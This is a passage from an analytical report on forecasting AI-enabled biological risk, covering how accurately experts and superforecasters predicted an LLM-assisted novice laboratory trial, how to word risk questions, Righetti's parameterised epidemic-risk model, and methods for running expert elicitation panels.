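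This result is encouraging, but it is an opinion about a hypothetical situation, and nobody has been able to check it. It is also easy to misquote, because the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the rise to 1.5% and later the fall to 0.4%. A reader could easily think that safeguards cut the figure from 1.5% to 0.4%, but the two numbers belong to different scenarios.

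### Forecasting the laboratory trial

The best evidence about who judges well comes from the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with LLMs or with only the internet. Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices in each arm would complete all three tasks. The table gives each group's median forecasts. The last column divides the LLM forecast by the internet-only forecast to show how much each group expected LLMs to help.

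| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts and virologists combined | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Virologists alone | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| 95% interval around the result | 2.2–14.7% | 1.4–12.8% | 0.24–2.62 |

Every group overestimated how well novices would do. The superforecasters' median forecasts were closest to the result, followed by those of the biosecurity experts and then those of the virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work.

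Only five of 76 people succeeded in one group and four of 77 in the other, so some of these misses could be bad luck. The bottom row shows which misses could be explained that way. The intervals for the two success rates are exact binomial intervals.

For novices with only the internet, the superforecasters' forecast of 8% and the whole panel's 12% are both inside the interval, so either could be the true rate. The virologists' 30% is far outside it. If 30% of such novices could do the work, fewer than one in a million trials of this size would produce five or fewer successes.

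All the median forecasts for novices with LLMs were too high for chance to explain the error well. The superforecasters came closest, but their median of 16% was still outside the interval. If the true rate were 16%, four or fewer successes would occur in fewer than one trial in 200.

The virologists were badly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may have been nearly right about how much difference an LLM would make. Their forecasts imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 1.3, which is the closest to the trial result and also close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all five tasks. The whole panel's forecasts imply that LLMs would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial was too small to rule that out. These are ratios of medians, so they may differ from what a typical member of each group expected.

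A decision-maker who wants to know the uplift from AI may care more about that ratio than about either success rate. The trial gives no good reason to think virologists judge the ratio worse than superforecasters do, but it does show that virologists' estimates of beginners' basic ability need checking. Their median estimate for novices without LLMs was about 23 percentage points too high. A mistaken view of AI can't explain that error, but the curse of expertise might. The trial's designers had also planned for success rates much higher than those observed.

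### How firm is the ranking?

To test whether the differences between the groups could be due to chance, Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, on both forecasts. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were the same. The four p-values ranged from 0.065 to 0.727, all above the usual 0.05 threshold, so none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the tests compare averages, and a few extreme answers can hide a difference between typical members of two groups.

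They also used the bootstrap, a method that creates many artificial panels by drawing forecasters at random from the real one, sometimes picking the same person more than once. They recalculated the medians for each panel. In more than 75% of the panels, the superforecasters had the lowest median forecast, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems generous because up to a quarter of the panels gave a different one.

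The makeup of the most accurate group provides somewhat better evidence. Parry and colleagues scored all participants on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards narrow ranges that contain the right answer. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance that all 17 virologists would miss the top 15 places would be about 1.5%. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off at a fifth was arbitrary. The scoring rule may also favour superforecasters because they have practice at expressing uncertainty, which is a different skill from understanding laboratory work.

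All 12 questions came from one exercise about one trial. If something unusual about that trial made novices fail, such as poor advice from the LLMs they used, cautious forecasters would have looked accurate on many questions at once. The ranking could change in a trial where novices did surprisingly well. It is reasonable to expect superforecasters to be at least as accurate as virologists on questions like these, but one trial is not enough to estimate the difference.

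### Too slow on test scores, too high on practical help

The resolved forecasts contain two large errors in opposite directions. Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a test, the VCT. They also expected novices with AI to do far better in a laboratory trial than the novices did. The same model, o3, matched a leading team on the VCT in April 2025 and was one of the LLMs available to novices in the trial from June.

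Experts overestimated what novices in the trial would achieve with AI, but underestimated how well models would score on the VCT. Adjusting all their forecasts in the same direction would therefore have made one of these errors larger. Experts seem to have misjudged both how quickly models would learn to answer hard questions and how much use beginners could make of the answers.

Superforecasters' predictions for the VCT were about as late as the experts', and they made the same error as the experts on the trial, though a smaller one. Their general forecasting skill evidently didn't make up for not knowing facts such as how fast the newest models were improving or how often beginners choose the wrong materials.

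These are only two cases, with different experts in each, so the pattern may not last. Repeating the trial would test it well. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that 7% of novices with LLMs would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the panel's answers for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, five successes is the only result in that range, and even if the true rate is 7%, the chance of exactly five is below 20%.

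That narrow range is the spread between the panelists' best guesses, and each of them may have been much less sure. Still, the panel may have overcorrected for its last mistake. Its guesses clustered very closely around a result based on four successes, although the true rate in 2025 could have been anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Its prediction of slow progress also depends on much better advice from newer models making little difference.

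### From laboratory work to catastrophe

The people who predicted the trial best disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe, so relying on them gives decision-makers little help with the question they mostly care about. The most accurate fifth of participants gave a median chance of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% among all participants. Within that fifth, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a roughly 70-fold difference.

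When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to suppose that 5% of novices succeeded at the core tasks in a trial, the median forecast of the outbreak risk was 0.3%. When they changed the 5% to 50%, it was 1.3%. So a tenfold increase in novices' success raised the median forecast about fourfold. But the panel's original forecasts of the outbreak risk differed 200-fold even within the middle half of the panel. Most of that disagreement must come from things that a trial of novices' laboratory skills can't settle, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak, how often laboratories have accidents, and how well health systems would respond.

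Learning the trial's results changed people's views in the expected direction, but not by much. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 people answered again. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall and from 0.18% to 0.10% in the most accurate group, where six people lowered their forecasts, eight kept them the same and one raised theirs. Lowering the forecasts was sensible because most people had expected LLMs to help more, and a modest change was enough because the trial covered only part of the risk.

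The forecasts also moved much closer together, which Parry and colleagues regard as a sign that the trial helped to build consensus. It may have, but the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, and people often move towards the group when they learn what others think. No comparison group saw the predictions without the results, so the two influences cannot be separated. The narrower spread makes the panel look more certain, but there is still no outcome to show that it has become more accurate.

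If two advisers disagree about how novices will perform with next year's models, the one who predicted the trial's results more accurately still deserves more weight than the one with the more impressive job title.

None of these studies included a sample of the public, so they can't show whether most non-experts would have done better or worse than the specialists. The superforecasters' results suggest that people can forecast a biological experiment fairly well without training in biology, but superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy, so their success isn't evidence that the average official, journalist or voter would do as well.

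The closest evidence on lay judgment comes from the trial's own participants, who judged only how much LLMs helped, or would have helped, their own work. Nobody asked them to predict the success rates. If Active Site or another group repeats the trial, it could cheaply ask a few hundred members of the public the panel's two questions before announcing the results.

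## Writing the question and breaking the risk into parts

Parry and colleagues could score their forecasters because they had asked for a countable result, the share of novices who would complete three laboratory tasks. "How dangerous is AI for biosecurity?" has no countable answer, so whoever commissions the judgement has to replace it with a question that everyone will understand the same way and that someone could eventually answer yes or no.

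### Rewriting a vague question

The first thing to choose is the event. Someone mainly worried about pandemics might begin with:

> How likely is a large human-caused epidemic?

"Large" needs to be defined with a number, and published thresholds vary widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI safety laws in California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Righetti counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, and the Forecasting Research Institute starts at 100,000. The right number depends on the decision. A threshold of 50 would suit someone planning emergency services for a city, but it would be of little use to a government deciding how much vaccine to stockpile.

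The question also needs a time period, and the wording should make clear whether the epidemic has to start or reach the threshold within it. Otherwise an outbreak that begins in December and kills most of its victims the following year could count for either year or neither.

> How likely is a human-caused epidemic that starts in 2028 and kills more than 100,000 people within three years?

"Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, so a question about misuse should say "deliberately". Adding "with the help of AI" could make the question hard to resolve, because investigators may never learn whether the attackers could have succeeded without a chatbot. They might find out whether the attackers used one, but a question about use would also count attackers who didn't need it.

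A question usually works better if its definition of the event doesn't mention AI and it asks for two probabilities, one for a world with the AI systems in question and one for a world without them. The difference between the two is the estimate of how much risk AI adds. As with laboratory trials, the right comparison depends on the decision the estimate is meant to inform. A question about the total effect of AI might compare today's systems with those of 2022.

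Finally, someone has to decide whether the event happened, so the question should say whose count of deaths to use and who will rule on the cause. A finished version might read:

> Will anyone deliberately start an epidemic in 2028 that causes more than 100,000 excess deaths within three years, by the World Health Organization's central estimate? Three named judges will rule by the end of 2032 on whether deliberate release is more likely than not. Give one probability assuming that the public can use today's AI systems with today's safeguards, and another assuming that it can use no AI system more capable than those of 2022.

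Only one of these two worlds can occur, so nobody can ever score both answers. The question also leaves out an attack that kills 90,000 people and any attack that uses a toxin. Several precise questions will cover a worry better than one question about a vaguely defined event.

Even specialists can misread a question that looks precise. In a survey Righetti used for his model, experts and superforecasters estimated how likely it was that an epidemic-capable design already existed. Their answers fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Some of those who answered above 95% cited viruses that had caused past pandemics but wouldn't necessarily cause a new one today. Many were also unsure whether to allow for public-health measures. Righetti gave these answers little weight. Asking a few people beforehand to explain what they thought the question meant would probably have caught both problems.

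### Two figures that seem to disagree

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 AI specialists assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For a category that includes AI-enabled weapons, they gave an average probability of 12% for a catastrophe by September 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, biosecurity and biology experts gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic in a single year. The first figure is 40 times the second, but the two cover different events and time periods, so the ratio doesn't show that AI specialists think the danger is 40 times as great.

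Part of the gap comes from the periods. If the chance of an event is p each year, its chance over five years is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

so 0.3% a year is about 1.5% over five years. The institute's higher figure, 1.5% a year if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test, becomes about 7.3%. These conversions assume that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when AI is changing quickly. They reduce the gap between 12% and the experts' main estimate from 40-fold to eightfold.

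The 12% also assumes that governments and organisations make what Saeri and colleagues call "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. If they carry on as they are, the figure is 21%, about 14 times the biosecurity experts' estimate. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of these efforts short and acknowledge that specialists may have imagined different policies, so the fall from 21% to 12% does not estimate the effect of any particular policy.

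Arithmetic can't remove the other differences:

| | MIT-led study | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Harm from cyberattacks, weapons of any kind or other mass harm | An epidemic |
| Threshold | For example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms | Over 100,000 deaths |
| Role of AI | Required | Not required |
| People asked | AI risk specialists | Experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology |
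| Figure reported | Mean | Median |

The financial threshold may matter most. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that each year. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI increased that by a fifth, the extra losses would be $100 billion a year, even if no one died. A specialist could therefore have given a high probability while thinking mostly about online crime.

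The biosecurity experts' question has a lower death threshold and doesn't require AI, so their figure should be higher if both groups were thinking about epidemics. But nobody asked the AI specialists what share of these catastrophes would be epidemics. If they had said one in eight, their 12% would imply about 1.5% for epidemics, the same as the biosecurity experts' estimate over five years.

The answer format may also have raised the specialists' figures. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and people given five levels may put a few points in each. Even with the extra efforts, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including the risk that AI systems work less well for some groups than for others. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and suggest that people who volunteer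 for such surveys may be unusually worried.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, gives as its first takeaway that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The definition of "catastrophic" comes further down the page, so a reader who stops at the takeaway may well think it means millions of deaths.

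### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else has happened. It is useful when people disagree about how fast AI will improve, because they can set that disagreement aside and say what would follow from a particular improvement. To get from conditional forecasts to an overall risk, a decision-maker also needs the probability of the condition:

P(attack) = P(attack if C) × P(C) + P(attack if not C) × (1 − P(C))

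Suppose the yearly risk is 1.0% if AI reaches some level of ability and 0.15% if it doesn't, and there is a 30% chance that it will. The overall risk is 0.3 × 1.0% + 0.7 × 0.15%, or about 0.4%. Someone who quotes the 1.0% without its condition makes the overall risk seem more than twice as high.

Readers can also easily mistake a conditional forecast for a causal claim. Experts might forecast a higher risk of attack if a government has just passed a strict biosecurity law, because governments often pass such laws after a scare, not because the law increases the risk. To estimate the law's effect, question writers should specify why it passed, for example by asking forecasters to assume that legislators adopted it on a fixed date and that no new threat prompted them.

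The condition needs to be defined as carefully as the event. "If AI can help novices" could describe almost any level of help. Righetti defines one of his conditions as a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who complete a demanding laboratory task by 10 percentage points. This is specific enough to test, and the Active Site trial provides a rough test. Its success rate was 1.4 points lower with LLMs than without them, and the data are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial used different tasks and many of its participants hadn't graduated, but it suggests that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not meet the condition.

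### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Forecasters often start from a base rate and adjust it for how the current case differs. For biological attacks, they have to decide which cases count as similar, and that choice can change their estimate a lot.

Righetti used a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of 581 attempts, 263 (45%) succeeded. The success rate was 26% for individuals acting alone and 20% for attempts involving biological agents. Only 48 attempts met both descriptions, and ten of those (21%) succeeded. These are the most relevant cases, but there are so few that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 34%. For comparison, he looked at plots to assassinate US presidents since the Second World War, in which 6% of attackers injured their target, and at major heists,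 78% of which succeeded. He treated these figures as lower and upper limits because neither crime is much like the one he was studying.

Public records also miss cases. There have been about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, a base rate from public incidents would underestimate the number of people who intend such an attack by a factor of at least 30. Failed and abandoned plots are especially likely to go unrecorded, so public records may also make the success rate look too high.

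A base rate also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is hard to defend when the question is whether a new technology has changed what people can do. But ignoring the past completely would be worse, because most of what determines whether an attack happens, including how many people want to carry one out, has little to do with AI.

### A model with six parameters

Breaking the risk into parts lets people use different evidence and experts for each part. Righetti did this for epidemics started by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five not working for a state or a terrorist organisation. His model has six parameters, which he estimates separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or technology, and everyone else. Arrows show what changes if AI becomes good enough to coach people through laboratory work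 and planning.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
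| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The label on the operational row in Righetti's summary tables must be wrong. It describes the row as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which would make people with PhDs much more likely to be stopped than people with no training. But in the section that derives the parameter, Righetti calls almost identical figures (65%, 26% and 26%) success rates, and explains that PhDs should have the highest. Treating the figures as success rates also gives an estimate of about 124,000 people who could carry out an attack without AI's help, which is much closer to Righetti's median of 89,000 than the roughly 306,000 obtained by treating them as failure rates.

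For biology PhDs without AI's help, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people who could succeed. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the yearly chance of an attack by someone in this group is about 0.60%. The same steps give 0.16% for graduates and 0.05% for everyone else, so the total for all three groups is 0.81%. A fifth of such attacks would become epidemics, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is about 0.16%. With AI's help, the yearly chances of an attack from the three groups are 1.2%, 3.4% and 1.0%, and the yearly risk of an epidemic rises to about 1.1%. Righetti reports epidemic risks of 0.15% without AI's help and 1.05% with it.

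Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, because people who manage one step are often better at the others too, as in the Active Site trial. Righetti accepted this point from his reviewers and wrote that he had raised the probability of operational success for less-trained people from about 20% to 50%. But his detailed table lists 26%, and another table lists 33%. With 50%, the yearly risk with AI's help would be about 2.0%, nearly twice the published figure.

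### Why the middle values can mislead

Righetti gave each parameter a range, had a computer draw values from those ranges 100,000 times and reported the median result. For the chance of an epidemic, the median is close to the result of multiplying one number per parameter. But for deaths, multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, while the simulated median is about 2,000.

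The difference arises because very uncertain quantities have long upper tails. Righetti's range for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million. Its geometric midpoint is 1 million, but the few largest possible epidemics raise the average to about 2.5 million. Multiplying a median by an average gives neither the median nor the average of the product.

Adding the medians of uncertain risks can also understate the total. Suppose a judge thinks each of two unrelated yearly risks is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Each risk has a median of 0.1%, so the medians add up to 0.2%. But the median of the total is 1.01%, because at least one risk is 1% in five of the nine possible combinations.

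For decisions, the judge's probability of an event next year should be the average of the possible risks, which in the example is 0.37%, not 0.1%. Righetti's 0.15% is the median of a range from 0.02% to 1.4%, and his 1.05% is the median of a range from 0.15% to about 13%. If the values follow a lognormal distribution, as is usual for such estimates, the averages are about 0.35% and 2.6%. Average deaths would be roughly four times his medians in both cases. He values the 12,000 extra deaths a year that he attributes to AI at about $100 billion, so using averages would make the case for safeguards considerably stronger. However, the averages depend heavily on the most extreme values, which are also the least certain.

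### Finding what drives the result

Changing one parameter at a time shows which disagreements matter. The table starts from Righetti's figures for the case without AI's help, which give a risk of 0.16%, and moves each parameter across his 90% range while holding the others fixed.

| Parameter | Range | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs who would try, per million | 0.03 to 3 | 0.05% to 1.2% |
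| Number of biology PhDs | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07% to 0.36% |
| Laboratory success of biology PhDs | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.34% |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.32% |
| Laboratory success of graduates | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.26% |

The number of trained biologists who would want to start an epidemic matters far more than anything else, and is among the hardest to find out. How well graduates would do in a laboratory is much easier to measure but matters least, because biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk in this version of the model.

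With AI's help, graduates become the largest source of risk, so the estimate depends much more on their laboratory success and on an assumption about their motives. Righetti assumes that twice as many graduates and untrained people would try once they knew that AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, which no laboratory trial can test, the yearly risk would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so nearly half the increase depends on it. Righetti's simulations show a more extreme interaction between laboratory success and the number of people who try. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% by itself leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, but also raising the number who would try to one per million increases expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year.

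Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025, spending about five hours each. They could change any parameter and then give a final estimate that differed from the model's. Although their overall estimates (0.1%, rising to 0.6% with AI's help) were close to Righetti's, the experts expected AI to help fewer people. They thought the number of people able to carry out an attack would grow from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti expected it to grow from 89,000 to 981,000.

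Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest. For some parameters, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. Several doubted that estimating operational success was useful, and one worried that errors would compound, adding "I lose track of what I think as I work through". This is a drawback of breaking a risk into parts. Asking for an overall estimate as well, as Righetti did, gives people a chance to notice when their estimates of the parts imply an overall risk they don't believe.

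### Should anyone put numbers on terrorism?

Engineers developed this kind of model for machines, but terrorists, unlike machines, can change their plans in response to defences. In 2008 a National Academies committee made this objection to the US Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, in a review subtitled *A Call for Change*. The department had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as though they were random events. The committee said that the department should model terrorists as intelligent adversaries, and that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults.

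Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2011) that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give the wrong probabilities, because attackers choose between options using information that the experts don't have. They recommended defences that work reasonably well across many possible attacker choices, instead of the best defence against the most likely choice.

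Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of success with one plan and 15% with another, and a new safeguard cuts the first plan's chance to 5%. A model in which the attacker keeps to the first plan would show the risk falling by three-quarters, but if the attacker switches to the second, it falls by only a quarter. In Righetti's model, more people try when AI makes success easier, but they don't respond to safeguards, so the model could exaggerate how much a particular safeguard would help.

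Similar models can also support opposite conclusions. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller put different numbers into similar equations and got vastly different estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism. Critics can reasonably say that in such cases the equations add only an appearance of precision.

The reply is that decisions about AI depend on assumptions about these quantities whether or not anyone writes them down. A company that releases a model without safeguards is acting as if the added risk is small. When the assumptions are explicit, other people can challenge them one at a time. Readers can enter their own values in the online version of Righetti's model. Without his published numbers, nobody could have found the wrong label on his operational row or worked out how much depends on his assumption about motives. Readers can't run these checks on a verbal judgement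 that the risk is "significant".

Anterola and colleagues model risk by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They give illustrative figures for cyberattacks. For biological risk, they judge the evidence too limited to support a number that companies could use as a safety threshold, and they use the model only to identify what evidence is missing.

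That seems too strict for a decision that can't wait, but sensible for a threshold that companies or regulators would have to enforce. The adaptive-attacker objection is strongest when someone uses a model to choose between safeguards. It is then worth running the model twice, once with attackers who keep to their original plan and once with attackers who switch to the best remaining plan. If a safeguard looks worthwhile only in the first run, the case for it depends on attackers not adapting.

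## Choosing the panel and running the elicitation

A decision-maker who wants to know whether experts think a risk is 0.1% or 10% needs an elicitation, which is a planned procedure for obtaining such numbers. Bringing knowledgeable people together isn't enough. In 2025 RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, invited about 25 experts to Paris to discuss AI and biosecurity, with questionnaires beforehand and three facilitated sessions. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* lists the themes they discussed and eight actions they proposed, but no probabilities. A workshop like this can show what experts want done, but not how likely they think a risk is.

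### Who should be on the panel

Choosing panel members to cover the component questions makes more sense than listing the best-known people in the field. Anterola and colleagues sort the obstacles facing an attacker by type, including missing information, physical barriers and missing tacit knowledge. AI evaluators, who test what models can do, are well placed to judge how much information a chatbot supplies, while laboratory scientists know more about tacit knowledge. Most existing tests of AI measure information, so a panel of mainly AI evaluators would be strongest on the part of the problem researchers already understand best.

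*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and related fields, where participants noted that few experts know both their own subject and AI well. A mixed panel makes up for this by letting members learn from each other. The table shows a hypothetical panel of 20 and which members would answer each of three questions.

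| Members | Number | How many novices would succeed in a laboratory? | What could design tools add? | How many people would attempt an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, including teachers of practical courses | 4 | Yes | Yes | |
| Protein engineers | 3 | | Yes | |
| Biosecurity specialists | 3 | Yes | | Yes |
| Terrorism specialists | 3 | | | Yes |
| AI evaluators | 3 | Yes | Yes | |
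| Superforecasters | 4 | Yes | | Yes |
| Total answering | 20 | 14 | 10 | 10 |

These group sizes follow *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues), which recommends 10 to 20 participants because accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. Some members will also drop out. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people forecast starfish numbers, water temperatures and other conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, and 18 left after the first round. At that rate, a group of ten would end up with seven or eight members.

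The reef study also suggests that credentials are a poor way to choose between qualified people. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise correlated meaningfully with accuracy, and peers had not recommended some of the most accurate participants. More confident people are also no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. Hemming and colleagues therefore accept anyone who can understand the questions. But most of their participants had a background in ecology, so the study doesn't show that people with no relevant knowledge would do as well.

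### Invitations and interests

Organisers often start by inviting people they know and asking them to suggest others, but the choice of network can determine the result. As an invented example, suppose 60% of all biosecurity specialists put a certain risk at 0.1% and the other 40% put it at 1%. A representative panel would have a median of 0.1%. If the shares were 30% and 70% in a professional network formed around catastrophic risks, a panel recruited there would have a median of 1%, ten times as high. Inviting more people from that network would make the estimate look more certain without making the panel more representative. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's recruitment of experts raised the same problem. A network of scientists who resent restrictions on their research could bias the result downwards.

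Peer recommendations can introduce other biases. Participants in the reef study recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the men's 80% ranges typically contained the true answer 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women. The recommendations didn't favour the better-calibrated group. The difference in calibration may not recur elsewhere, because sex was the only one of many characteristics that clearly predicted performance.

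It is safer to recruit through several routes, such as professional societies, university departments, forecasting groups and people who have publicly disagreed with each other. If the organiser records how each member was recruited, an analyst can check whether answers differ by route. The organiser should also report how many people declined. The reef study's organisers invited 305 people, of whom 101 agreed to take part, 76 answered the first round and 58 finished.

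Each member should also declare their employer, funding, investments, contracts with AI companies and published positions on the question. These interests don't always justify leaving someone out. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes an elicitation for a clinical trial in which two of the three experts had helped write the trial's grant application. They knew the subject well but had a reason to hope the trial would succeed. With a larger panel, an analyst can publish the results both with and without such members.

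Independence matters more when a panel's answer will decide whether a company may release a model. Jackson and colleagues warn against letting an organisation audit an AI developer it has provided services to. An evaluator who relies on a company for contracts or early access to models could still give evidence to the panel without contributing an estimate.

### Preparing the panel

Panel members need the same evidence pack, but giving them all of it at the start can pull their estimates towards the figures in it. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025) asked 114 public-health officials and other specialists at a US workshop to forecast Pennsylvania's coming influenza season. They received brief background information and had five minutes per question. Several based their forecasts of peak hospitalisations on recent seasons, none of which had peaked above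 1,299. The actual peak was 4,318, an outcome to which the group had given a probability of only 5%. A simple computer model gave it 7%, so the season was hard to predict by either method, but one participant admitted to leaning instinctively towards the historical data.

Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends holding back most background data until after the first estimates. For AI-enabled biological risk, the organiser could split the pack in two. Before the first round, members would get what they need to understand the questions:

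- definitions of the event and the people involved
- the exact AI models, with version numbers and release dates
- whether the models' safeguards are on, and what other software they can use
- what the comparison group can use

The organiser can leave trial results, base rates and other people's forecasts until the discussion, although members may look things up themselves. If a company releases a new model partway through, the panel should keep answering about the listed versions, and the organiser can add a separate question about the new one.

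Experts who answer remotely can misread the quantities or the evidence, which can make them seem to disagree when they don't, according to *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025). A briefing call and a review of the draft questions by two outside specialists both help, but neither catches every problem. In a reef study, the agencies that collect the data reviewed the 14 questions, but two still turned out to be ambiguous once the first answers came in.

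Training in probabilities is quick, and good evidence supports it. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues report on four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that randomly assigned some participants to training. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The tournament questions resolved within months and rarely involved tiny probabilities, so training may help less with forecasts of biological catastrophes. The panel's training should include practice at distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, which many people treat as the same.

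Practice questions can be about subjects other than biology. Hemming and colleagues suggest the weather or stock prices, because panel members soon see how often their ranges contain the answer. They also advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day. Righetti's model has six parameters, which might each have to be estimated for three groups of people, with and without AI's help. That could require up to 36 estimates, so a panel would need at least two days or would have to divide up the questions.

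The panel also needs rules for sensitive information. Members can usually explain an estimate by saying how often a kind of work fails and why, without describing how to do it. In the reef study, participants sent their comments to a facilitator, who circulated them once a day. A facilitator with biosecurity training could do the same, removing hazardous details first. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured publishing general findings widely and restricting detailed scenarios to trusted bodies. Members should know before they start who will see their reasons, and whether confidentiality agreements with AI companies prevent them from sharing what they know.

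### Three protocols

Widely used procedures for questioning a panel include Delphi, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") and the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Members read a briefing | Members join a briefing call and investigate the questions | The organiser also writes seed questions |
| First answers | Private estimates with written reasons | Private estimates with ranges | Individual interviews on the seed questions and the real ones |
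| Contact between members | Anonymous summaries of estimates and reasons | Discussion led by a facilitator, with estimates shown under code names | Members don't need to see each other's answers |
| Final answers | Members revise over further rounds | Members revise once, in private | The interview answers stand |
| Combined result | Usually an average or median | Usually an average | An average weighted by performance on the seed questions |
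| Main protection | Against deference to senior or forceful members | Against misread questions and overconfidence | Against trusting reputation over measured performance |

According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. If 12 experts each spent ten hours at $300 an hour, their fees alone would come to $36,000. The MIT-led study of AI risks used Delphi with 272 specialists, a number that would be hard to include in a discussion.

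Delphi has the most direct evidence of being more accurate than an ordinary meeting. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found that of eight studies comparing Delphi groups with groups that simply talked, Delphi was more accurate in five, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Eight studies is a small number, though, and much of the research they reviewed used students answering general-knowledge questions.

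An IDEA elicitation takes two to six weeks for up to 30 questions, after two weeks to four months of preparation. The reef study took five weeks and needed little more than a conference call, email and PDF forms. On its error score, where zero is perfect, the typical individual scored 0.042 in the first round. Averaging the answers within each of eight groups lowered the typical score to about 0.032, and discussion and revision lowered it further to 0.027. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time after discussion, up from 69% before.

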